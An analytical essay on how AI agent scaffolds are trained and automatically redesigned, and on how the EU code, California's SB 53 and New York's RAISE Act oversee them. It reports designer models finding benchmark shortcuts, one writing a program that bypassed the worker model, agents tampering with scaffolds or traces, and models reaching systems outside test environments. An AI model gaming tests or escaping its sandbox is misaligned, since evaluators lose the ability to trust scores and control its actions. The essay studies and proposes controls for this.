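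### Training a model together with its scaffold

Labs can also build an elicitation technique into the model, as they did with step-by-step prompting. For a scaffold, a lab runs the model inside it on many tasks, rewards the successful attempts and updates the weights. The model gradually learns when to call each tool and what to do with the output. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Code and Codex as "co-designed" with their makers' models.

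Some models need this training because they make poor use of a good scaffold. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several models access to "skills", files of instructions that a model can load when needed. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in 96% of its attempts, while the small open model Qwen3-32B did so in 25%. In one failed attempt, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the loading request inside a longer command, so the software ignored it. After loading a skill, Qwen3-32B followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

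Lin and colleagues recommend training models to load such material and keep following it throughout a long task. An outsider can write a better skill, but teaching the model to use it requires fine-tuning.

When a model's weights are open, outsiders can train the model and its scaffold together. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold. On a text-classification test, it did about as well as a system that used a much stronger model to design the scaffold.

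Joint training makes labs' elicitation work hard to measure. Suppose a model scores 40% in a plain scaffold and 60% in an independent developer's scaffold. The lab trains its next model on successful runs in a similar scaffold, and the new model scores 58% in the plain scaffold and 62% in the developer's. In a study that measures builders' contributions by the difference their scaffolds make, the developer's contribution would fall from 20 points to 4. The lab's elicitation work would not be counted at all, because the 18-point gain in the plain scaffold would look like the result of a better model.

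This biases public counts against labs. But crediting the lab with all 18 points would also be wrong if it took the idea from the developer, or if some of the gain came from unrelated improvements in training. Measuring how much of the gain came from the scaffold runs would require training a second version of the model without them, which only the lab could do for a closed model.

### How an AI system improves a scaffold

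Qian and colleagues' experiment, in which strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, is one example of a method that researchers now use widely. It usually involves two roles, a designer that changes the scaffold and a worker that attempts tasks in it. One model can fill both roles. The process is a loop:

1. The designer reads the current scaffold and the results so far, and proposes a change.
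2. The worker attempts a set of practice tasks in the changed scaffold.
3. Software scores the attempts and saves their traces, which are records of every message, tool call and result.
4. The software keeps the change if the score improves, and the designer starts again.

In *Meta-Harness*, Claude Opus 4.6 designed scaffolds while running in Claude Code. It could read a folder of the code, scores and traces from every earlier attempt, and in the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds and took a few hours.

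The traces were the most important part of the folder. On the text-classification practice tasks, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the designer could read them, 34.6% when it could see only code and scores, and 34.9% when it saw code, scores and a written summary. With the traces, the designer could work out why a scaffold had failed. In one run, the designer's first two proposals each combined a change to the program's structure with a new prompt, and both lowered the score. It guessed that the prompt had caused the drop, tested the structural changes separately, and eventually chose a safer addition that gave the best result of the run.

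Most individual changes are ones a careful engineer would make. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes several such changes by a system that rewrites its own scaffold while trying to make programs run faster. One change made the scaffold recover the session when the command line closed, instead of stopping with an error. Another had the worker alternate runs of the old and new versions of a program whenever an apparent speed gain was small enough to be noise.

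Work on self-improving harnesses is growing fast. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a paper that proposes a common framework for these systems, cites at least eight from 2026, most of them from August or later. It also cites work on agents that tamper with their scaffolds or traces. Such tampering would undermine a loop that uses traces to decide what to change.

### Do the gains carry over?

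A scaffold that does better on its practice tasks may not do better on other tasks. Besides *Meta-Harness* and the study by Lin and colleagues, two experiments give evidence on this. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models as designers, and *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had each of three open models improve its own scaffold. The table shows some of the main results from all four studies.

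| Study | Designer | Worker | Tasks | Gain | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Harness* | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Text classification | 7.7 points over the best hand-made scaffold | Yes, 2.9 points on nine new datasets |
| *Meta-Harness* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.7 points over a hand-made scaffold it started from | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Search, office and general tasks | 16.6 points over a bare scaffold | Yes, all 448 test tasks were new |
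| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-5 | GLM-5 | AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 40.6 points over a minimal scaffold | Yes, 36.7 points on separate tasks, but these helped to select the changes |
| Lin and colleagues | Best of three models | Qwen3-235B | SWE-bench Verified | 19.3 points over the starting scaffold | Within the benchmark: each task counted before the designer learned from it |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. *Meta-Harness* started from strong scaffolds on Terminal-Bench and gained about one and a half tasks out of 89. Huang and colleagues started from a scaffold with little more than a command line. Their overall score weights five benchmarks equally, and the two that involve searching for information account for 13 of the 16.6 points gained. GPT-5.6 Sol built the worker a web-search tool, a tool for fetching pages and a program that removed clutter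 from them. These were useful, but any human builder would have added a search tool too.

GPT-5.6 Sol's final score of 46.3 was close to the 47.5 scored by a set of scaffolds that people made for the different kinds of task. But the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher. They also ran each experiment only once.

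As the designer, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the score by 9.4 points for less than a dollar, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost over $500. These prices exclude the cost of running the worker on the practice tasks, but they suggest that a hobbyist could afford a designer.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks whose traces the designer never saw. But the software used the scores on those hidden tasks to decide which changes to keep. A change passed if neither the practice score nor the hidden score fell and at least one rose. Suppose a change has no real effect, and each score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance and stays the same with probability *t*. If the two scores vary independently, the change passes with probability

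$$P(\text{pass}) = \left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^2 - t^2$$

This is about 30% when *t* is between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the changes that passed may therefore have been useless, and lucky scores may have inflated the smaller gains. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5's hidden-task score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts. Its 36.7-point gain on AppWorld is too large for luck to explain.

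### Does a better designer matter?

Lin and colleagues found that the choice of designer made little difference. Average gains across seven designers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On one of the three benchmarks, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, the two models wrote skills with essentially the same steps, and Opus solved the task with either skill.

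The choice of worker mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the much stronger Opus 4.6. The weak model often failed to use the new material, and the strong one already solved most of the tasks that it was likely to solve. (These figures use the best of three designers for each worker, which exaggerates them somewhat.)

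Huang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since final scores ranged from 35.9 with the weakest designer to 46.3 with the strongest. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues' designers could write new tools and rebuild the whole scaffold, while Lin and colleagues' designers could change only skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and stored memories. A small model can apparently write good advice, but building a search system takes more skill.

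### Shortcuts and extra attempts

Two studies suggest that many of the reported gains don't come from better design. Wang and colleagues compared the redesign loop with running the worker several times. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and didn't let the models see the test results. The starting scaffold averaged 68.2%. Having the model choose the best of five independent attempts raised the average to 72.3%, while five rounds of redesign lowered it to 67.4%.

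They then let the designer learn from 45 tasks with test results, used 10 more to select the best scaffold, and tried it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the redesign. A test of 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, but not one as large as Huang and colleagues found from a bare scaffold.

Long, unfamiliar video games gave a very different result. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite the scaffold as it played. It wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive images. But each scaffold was meant to suit one game, so the result doesn't show that it would help with another.

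Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided each gain into three parts. They gave the original scaffold *H₀* as much computation as the finished scaffold *Ĥ* used, and called this version *H₀*-scale. They also disabled any shortcuts they could find in the finished scaffold, and called that version *Ĥ*-neutral. If *S* is the score on the practice tasks, then

$$S(\hat H)-S(H_0)=\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{shortcuts}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

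In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Better design accounted for at most the remaining third, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

One shortcut came from a flaw in a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option said that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was always right, and all three improvement methods in the study found this pattern. With its finished scaffold, one small model then correctly answered all 53 new questions that included such an option, but only 31% of the others. Some leaderboard agents, by contrast, had contained the test answers.

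In another case, the worker, a tiny Qwen model, had to find objects in a simulated household and put them somewhere. The designer, Opus 4.8, wrote a 503-line program for it that solved every practice task without calling the model. The program listed likely places for 47 objects. It also did well on new tasks, including types that Ding and colleagues had held back, probably because Opus already knew the benchmark from its training. A test on new tasks can therefore miss a shortcut if the designer knows more about the benchmark than it could learn from the practice tasks.

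The averages depend on the choice of benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, four of the five scaffolds with significant gains involved no detected shortcuts. But two of those four did worse than the original on new tasks, so a scaffold that gains without an obvious shortcut isn't necessarily better.

### How much research do labs' models do?

Labs report how much of their internal work AI does. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working unaided in October, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In October, Infobae reported on a securities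 filing in which Anthropic said Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

None of these figures measures progress in elicitation. A lab's research and development includes training new models and running experiments, and most code has nothing to do with scaffolds. Even code written for a scaffold may not make the agent more capable, as the 35 releases of Qwen Code showed. OpenAI's figure also combines several changes. Its success rate could double because the models improved, staff built better scaffolds, or researchers learned which tasks to hand over.

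A lab could measure AI's contribution more directly by recording each scaffold change and whether a person or a model proposed it, then running the old and new scaffolds with the same model on tasks the designer hadn't seen. If models proposed 80% of the changes but people proposed the three that raised scores most, the usual figures would be very misleading.

### Who is the source when an AI does the work?

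Suppose a hobbyist wants an open-weight model on his own computer to transcribe and sort old family letters. He rents a lab's model to improve the scaffold he wrote, leaves it running in a loop overnight, and by morning has a new scaffold that makes far fewer mistakes. The hobbyist, the lab and the AI system each have some claim to be the source of the improvement. The table compares this case with the text-classification experiment in *Meta-Harness*.

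| Question | Hobbyist's scaffold | *Meta-Harness* |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | The hobbyist | Researchers at Stanford, MIT and the company KRAFTON |
| Who designed the scaffold? | The lab's model, starting from the hobbyist's version | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, starting from scaffolds that people had written |
| Who paid? | The hobbyist | Funders including OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, with computing credits from KRAFTON |
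| Who could have stopped it? | The hobbyist, or the lab while the search was running | The researchers, or Anthropic while the search was running |

OpenAI helped fund the *Meta-Harness* experiment, in which a competitor's model improved the performance of OpenAI's own open-weight model. The result appears publicly as an academic paper. No single label would cover all of this, so the right one depends on what the count is for.

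In a study of why people innovate, the source is the hobbyist, because he had the need and is a user in von Hippel's terms. The AI system is the source if the study asks whether AI is replacing human engineers. The lab may also deserve part of the credit, because its training gave the AI system its knowledge. In Ding and colleagues' household example, most of the design probably came from that knowledge.

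Oversight depends most on who could have stopped the improvement, and that changes over time. While the search is running, the lab can cut off the hobbyist's access to the designer. Once the scaffold is finished, it runs with an open model on the hobbyist's computer, and the lab can no longer control it. If the scaffold used the lab's own model instead, the lab could still refuse service.

Cutting off access might also achieve little. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B gained 9.7 points as a designer, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. A hobbyist who lost access to the best model could still get much of the improvement from an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

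It is harder to separate people's contributions from the AI's when a scaffold keeps what it learns. *EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two companies that can save prompts, skills and parts of workflows from one study for use in later ones. With GPT-5.4, it averaged 58.0% on ten scientific, coding and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for Codex with the same model. People designed its basic structure and much of the workflow for particular kinds of task, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from their work and how much from what the AI learned.

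After a year of use, such a scaffold could contain hundreds of pieces written by several models for people with different goals. A dataset that records only the project's owner would list it as the work of a university and two companies. To trace one of its abilities, a researcher would need to know which model wrote each piece, whose task it was for and who approved keeping it.

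## Oversight of improvements made by labs and agent companies

Labs and agent companies are identifiable businesses, so legislatures can impose legal duties on them and suppliers can impose contractual ones, which isn't possible with anonymous forum users. But most current rules apply to a model and its training, and cover scaffolds only indirectly, if at all.

| Text | Who has to follow it | What it requires on testing |
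|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | State-of-the-art elicitation, including scaffolds and tools |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties starting at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework that the developer designs |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models in New York, with extra duties that depend on revenue | Publish safety protocols |
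| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Monitor capabilities, with internal and outside checks |

### Testing before release

The most detailed rules for testing a model before release are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter's chairs wrote it with roughly 5 to 15 developers in mind, according to their statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

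Signatories of the code must elicit a model's abilities with "at least state-of-the-art techniques", such as fine-tuning the model or changing its run-time computation, scaffold, tools or prompts. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and must also match the way people are likely to use it. That includes the scaffolds in products that already run on similar models, if the lab knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

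Under the second standard, a lab's tests should account for agent companies' work. In April 2026, several outside agents scored higher on public leaderboards with Claude Opus 4.6 than Claude Code did with the same model. Anthropic would therefore struggle to argue that testing its next model only in Claude Code matched the model's expected use.

The first standard is harder to apply because it depends on who the attacker is. The code's security rules describe one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a lab used this group as its standard for elicitation, two weeks of prompt-writing by one engineer would fall short.

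Even careful testers can miss an improvement that nobody has published. The European Commission defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research and technology. A regulator can compare a lab's test scaffold with the best public ones, but not with one that a startup keeps secret or one that another team at the same lab finished last week.

The labs' frameworks have used similarly general wording. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required tests on models without safety training, with enough resources to represent realistic attackers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for approximating everything an adversary could extract from a model, using the best scaffolds then available. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had testers equip models with scaffolds and other aids to assess the systems people were likely to build.

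The labs' disclosures in practice varied more than the wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' disclosures with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic linked particular techniques to particular tests, such as rewriting prompts after studying failures in tests of weapons knowledge. For GPT-5, OpenAI named methods such as scaffolding but didn't specify which methods it used in which tests. Google DeepMind reported the number of attempts and the time limits for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported nothing on elicitation for the models compared. The comparison dates from November 2025, so some developers' disclosures may have improved since.

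American rules leave more to the developer. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds and uses outside assessors. The developer must follow that framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The law's section on frameworks sets no standard for elicitation, so a lab that tested only with simple prompts and truthfully described this would apparently comply.

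New York's law is similar. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment defines "large" developers by revenue instead of computation. The final law does not require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An auditor might have checked whether a lab's testers used its best scaffold.

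The White House Accord does include outside auditors. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA signed it, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, and an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee should each check that the monitoring works. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves", and the agreement creates no legal requirements.

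Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January. The value of these audits for elicitation will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who confirms only that a lab ran its tests would miss a weak scaffold. Rerunning a few of those tests in a better scaffold would reveal the problem.

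The US government also reviews some models before release, but it keeps the terms confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump in a September letter to publish them. Until the terms are public, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers use good scaffolds, or any at all.

### Disclosing the scaffold and sharing it with evaluators

Disclosure lets readers judge how hard the testers tried. A score alone can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues collected results in which Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent scaffold and 72–75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. They argue that leaderboards should either test all models in one named scaffold or vary the scaffold systematically and report how much it changes the scores.

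The number of attempts matters just as much. In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5 credit for a challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeded, while Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. A useful disclosure would therefore list the scaffold's version, the tools, the limits on tokens and time, the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them.

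Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report that explains how they elicited the model's capabilities. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator who reads them might notice an agent that kept failing to format its commands, as small models did in badly matched scaffolds. But five samples would often miss a rarer fault. If a bug spoils one attempt in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples contains it.

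Outside evaluators need the scaffold itself, but the code is less clear about whether they are entitled to it. It entitles them to adequate access, and its examples include the model's written reasoning, its system prompt and a version with few safety restrictions, but not internal scaffolds. Evaluators must still achieve state-of-the-art elicitation, so they have a good argument for access to any internal scaffold that outperforms the public ones. The code also suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

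OpenAI's assurance to METR covered only techniques that improved performance "drastically". A numerical threshold would be better. The contract could require a lab to disclose any technique that raises a model's time horizon by 10% or more. Because smaller gains can add up, it could also require the lab to let evaluators run the best combination of techniques it has found.

Evaluators will still test an old version. Codex CLI averaged 12.4 releases a week in the study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, so about 50 new versions could come out during a 20-business-day evaluation. Most would change little, but the evaluator would have to check that.

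### How large a safety margin?

The EU code requires a safety margin that accounts for later capability gains and for capabilities that testing failed to reveal, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Anthropic's 2024 policy also had staff informally estimate how much additional training and elicitation could raise the results before the next full test.

The forecast can be turned into a rule. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches *D*, and testers measure a horizon of *T*. Before the next test, work on prompts, tools and scaffolds may multiply that horizon by as much as *g*. The model stays below the danger level only if

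$$gT < D, \quad\text{which means}\quad T < \frac{D}{g}$$

The lab therefore has to act when the measured horizon reaches *D/g*, for example by delaying release or adding safeguards. If it waits until the measured horizon reaches *D*, someone else's scaffold may already have taken the model past the danger level.

To see how much this costs, one can express *g* in months of progress between models. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the time *m* that new models take to gain a factor of *g* is

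$$m = 3.6 \times \log_2 g$$

With *g* = 1.5, the lab acts about 2.1 months of model progress earlier than it would with no margin. The next table uses a danger level of 20 hours.

| Possible gain before the next test (*g*) | Act at a measured horizon of | Months of model progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18.2 hours | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 16 hours | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 hours | 2.1 |
| 2 | 10 hours | 3.6 |
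| 3 | 6.7 hours | 5.7 |

The 20-hour figure comes from METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best public models have since passed that level on METR's newer tasks, so the figure is only an example.

The rule assumes that a horizon measured mostly on software tasks is a guide to danger, which may be wrong for biology or persuasion. It also assumes that better elicitation multiplies the horizon by the same factor whatever the starting level. *g* has to be a high estimate, because if a lab used the median, about half of the models that only just passed would become dangerous before the next test. Converting to months also assumes that the 3.6-month trend continues.

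The rule also does not account for measurement error, which may be larger than *g*. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, but the 95% interval reached 350 minutes, or 2.2 times as long. A lab would need a margin of 3.2, or about six months of progress, to cover both the top of that interval and a *g* of 1.5. That margin is probably too cautious, because both errors are unlikely to be that large at once.

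METR used a different kind of margin, forecasting the longest time horizon that OpenAI's next models might plausibly reach within six months. It shifted the starting point back by 60 days to allow for models OpenAI might already have been using internally. Its worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, so an unexpected elicitation gain would have had to multiply the horizon by almost 1.5 to reach 20 hours.

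More frequent tests allow a smaller margin. If outside work lengthened a model's horizon by 10% a month, the horizon would grow by 77% in six months and 33% in three. With a danger level of 20 hours, the lab would have to act at 11.3 hours if it tested twice a year and at 15 hours if it tested quarterly.

### When to test again

A lab can decide when to retest by the calendar, by the amount of training, or by the results of a small standing test.

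| Trigger | Does it catch a new scaffold? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Yes, at the next date | The scaffold may be in use for months first |
| Training compute | No | A scaffold requires no training |
| Measured capability | Yes, if someone runs the test with it | Noise, and gains that arrive in small steps |

The labs' early frameworks tied new tests to both time and compute. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation work, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

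Testing at fixed intervals eventually catches every kind of improvement, provided that testers use current scaffolds. But as progress speeds up, more changes between tests. When horizons doubled every seven months, the best model's horizon grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it grows by a factor of 3.2. Part of that growth comes from new models, which get their own tests, but people can also use those models to improve scaffolds.

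Training compute can't work as a trigger for scaffolds. SB 53 counts the computation for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification of the model. Let *C* be that total. Someone who writes a new scaffold and changes no weights adds nothing:

$$C_{\text{after}} = C_{\text{before}} + 0$$

The score may rise by 20 points while *C* stays the same. Counting run-time computation as well would add little to *C*. Suppose an AI system designs a scaffold by reading and writing 10 billion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At about two operations per parameter per token, designing the scaffold takes 2 × 10²¹ operations. If the original training took 5 × 10²⁶, this adds 0.0004%.

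SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Each large developer explains in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A lab could count a major new scaffold as a substantial modification, but it could also argue that the scaffold doesn't modify the model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

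With a capability trigger, the lab runs the same model on a small set of tasks in each important new scaffold and starts a full assessment if the score rises enough. The lab should compare each score with that of the last fully tested version. If ten successive releases each lengthened the horizon by 4%, no release would look important compared with the one before it, but together they would lengthen the horizon by 48%.

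Noise limits how often a lab can usefully run this test. If the lab tested all of its 12.4 releases a week, and each test had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, it would get one about every three weeks. A second run on different tasks would remove most of these false alarms.

The EU code combines these approaches. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools, more run-time computation and changes in the products that use the model, so a new scaffold can qualify. A lab that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before selling it. Labs must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The code's main weakness is that most of its examples depend on the word "materially", for which it gives no numerical threshold.

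### Duties of agent companies

An agent company that doesn't change a model's weights has few duties under these rules. The EU code covers model developers, and its introduction excludes systems that other firms build with their models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS.

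The European Commission applies this test by measuring computation rather than capability. The modification has to use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, this means at least about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so most fine-tuning would fall far below one third, and the measure doesn't apply to scaffolds. A company whose modification exceeds one third has to document only that modification. The Commission defends the high threshold as letting most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

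Contracts can fill some of the gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises model providers and their licensees to settle in their contracts who is responsible for what. A lab could require large customers to report when their agent does much better than the lab's own tool on an agreed test, and to keep logs of the run. The logs could show whether a high score came from copied answers, as some of ForgeCode's did. The lab could also require customers to pass on incident reports and to identify the users behind risky requests.

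Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and a lab may not want to enforce them against the customers that get the most from its model, since those customers may also spend the most on it. An agent company can also switch to a competing lab with easier terms, or to an open-weight model whose use no supplier monitors. A legal minimum that applied to every lab would keep companies from avoiding oversight by switching labs, but not by switching to an open-weight model.

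Labs can also monitor the traffic to models they host. A lab sees the instructions, tool descriptions and results that the scaffold sends, along with the model's replies. It could notice that one customer's agents had started to finish much longer tasks. But it can't see code that runs without calling the model, such as the program Opus 4.8 wrote for Ding and colleagues' household tasks. If an agent divides its work between suppliers, as ByteDance's SWE-bench entry did with models from Anthropic and Google, each lab sees only part of it. Some customers also have contracts that prevent the lab from storing their data.

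European law already requires labs to explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, including agent companies. Agent companies have to share much less with labs. Under the EU code, signatories should monitor how people use their models, for example by watching code repositories and forums, and give other companies a way to report serious incidents.

Incident reporting starts after harm has occurred, so it can't prevent the first case, and a dangerous new scaffold that nobody has misused produces no report. Signatories of the EU code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. All these duties apply to the model's developer.

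That developer may know little about what happened. New York's law lets the developer describe the limits of its knowledge in its report when an unaffiliated company has modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The report is then honest but lacks the most useful information. Requiring the agent company to keep its logs and hand them over would fix that at little cost.

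California's definitions leave a wider gap. If an agent broke into a company's servers but injured nobody, the break-in would count as a critical incident only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. If most of the ability came from the scaffold, the lab might argue that it had nothing to report, and the agent company would have no duty to report either. The agent company could still report voluntarily, because California accepts reports from the public.

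### When an AI system designs the scaffold

A lab that uses a model to redesign its own scaffolds may gain capability without releasing anything. Rules that apply only after a release would miss that gain, so the relevant checks are on internal use.

California's SB 53 has the clearest requirements. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

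A typical run in *Meta-Harness* took a few hours. If each run took four hours and started from the previous result, a lab could complete about 540 runs in three months. Most runs after the first few would probably achieve little, but the Office would learn of a large gain only afterwards, and only if the lab thought it affected catastrophic risk.

The EU code requires signatories to outline in their reports how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. European rules can also apply to a model that a lab hasn't released, because under the European Commission's guidelines a model counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service. The rules might therefore cover a lab that used an unreleased model to write a scaffold it sells. The lab could reply that the model was useful but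 not essential. The guidelines also aren't legally binding.

Inside the lab, four checks would make such a search easier to control:

1. Software records every change to the scaffold, which model proposed it and who approved it.
2. The designing model can't edit the tests, the logs or its own permissions.
3. A person approves any new tool that can affect systems outside the test environment.
4. The lab runs a full assessment when the total gain since the last one reaches the *g* it had allowed for.

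The second and third checks address a problem that has already occurred. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment, and Mascellino connects the Accord's language on unintended access to those disclosures. A lab that tries harder to draw out a model's abilities is also running a more capable agent, so it needs to isolate the test more strongly.

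These checks don't cover an agent company that rents a model to redesign its scaffold. The lab could detect this because the same customer would send thousands of similar tasks along with requests to rewrite code. But ordinary software testing produces much the same pattern.

### Cost, secrecy and the case for relying on margins

Retesting probably costs more in skilled staff than in computation. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt. One attempt at each task would use at most about 5.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $11,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Staff have to read the transcripts, fix broken tasks and adapt the scaffold. Tests of biological knowledge may also need human participants, and no lab could repeat those for every release.

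Secrecy is a more serious objection for agent companies. A scaffold may be most of what the company owns, and the lab that supplies its model often sells a competing product. If Anthropic could demand the code of every agent that outperformed Claude Code, the agent companies that use its models would be right to worry. A company could instead give its scaffold to an independent evaluator, which would run the tests and tell the lab only the size of the gain. METR's agreement with OpenAI is a precedent, although agent companies may likewise ask for the right to approve what the evaluator publishes.

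Existing rules also separate what regulators see from what the public sees. Under the EU code, labs publish summaries and give the AI Office their full reports, except for anything national security laws require them to remove. California lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify what they removed. Some secrecy makes the public safer, because a scaffold that draws out a dangerous ability is useful to anyone who wants that ability.

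A lab could object that inspections and contract terms are unnecessary because a modest margin should cover later gains. In controlled experiments, swapping one competent scaffold for another usually changes a strong model's score by only a few points.

A few points can be more than they seem, however. METR fits a curve on which success falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 30 minutes and a 50% chance at 162 minutes. On a curve with that slope, if a new scaffold raises success on the 162-minute tasks from 50% to 50% + *x*, the time horizon grows by approximately

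$$g = \left(\frac{0.5+x}{0.5-x}\right)^{1.2}$$

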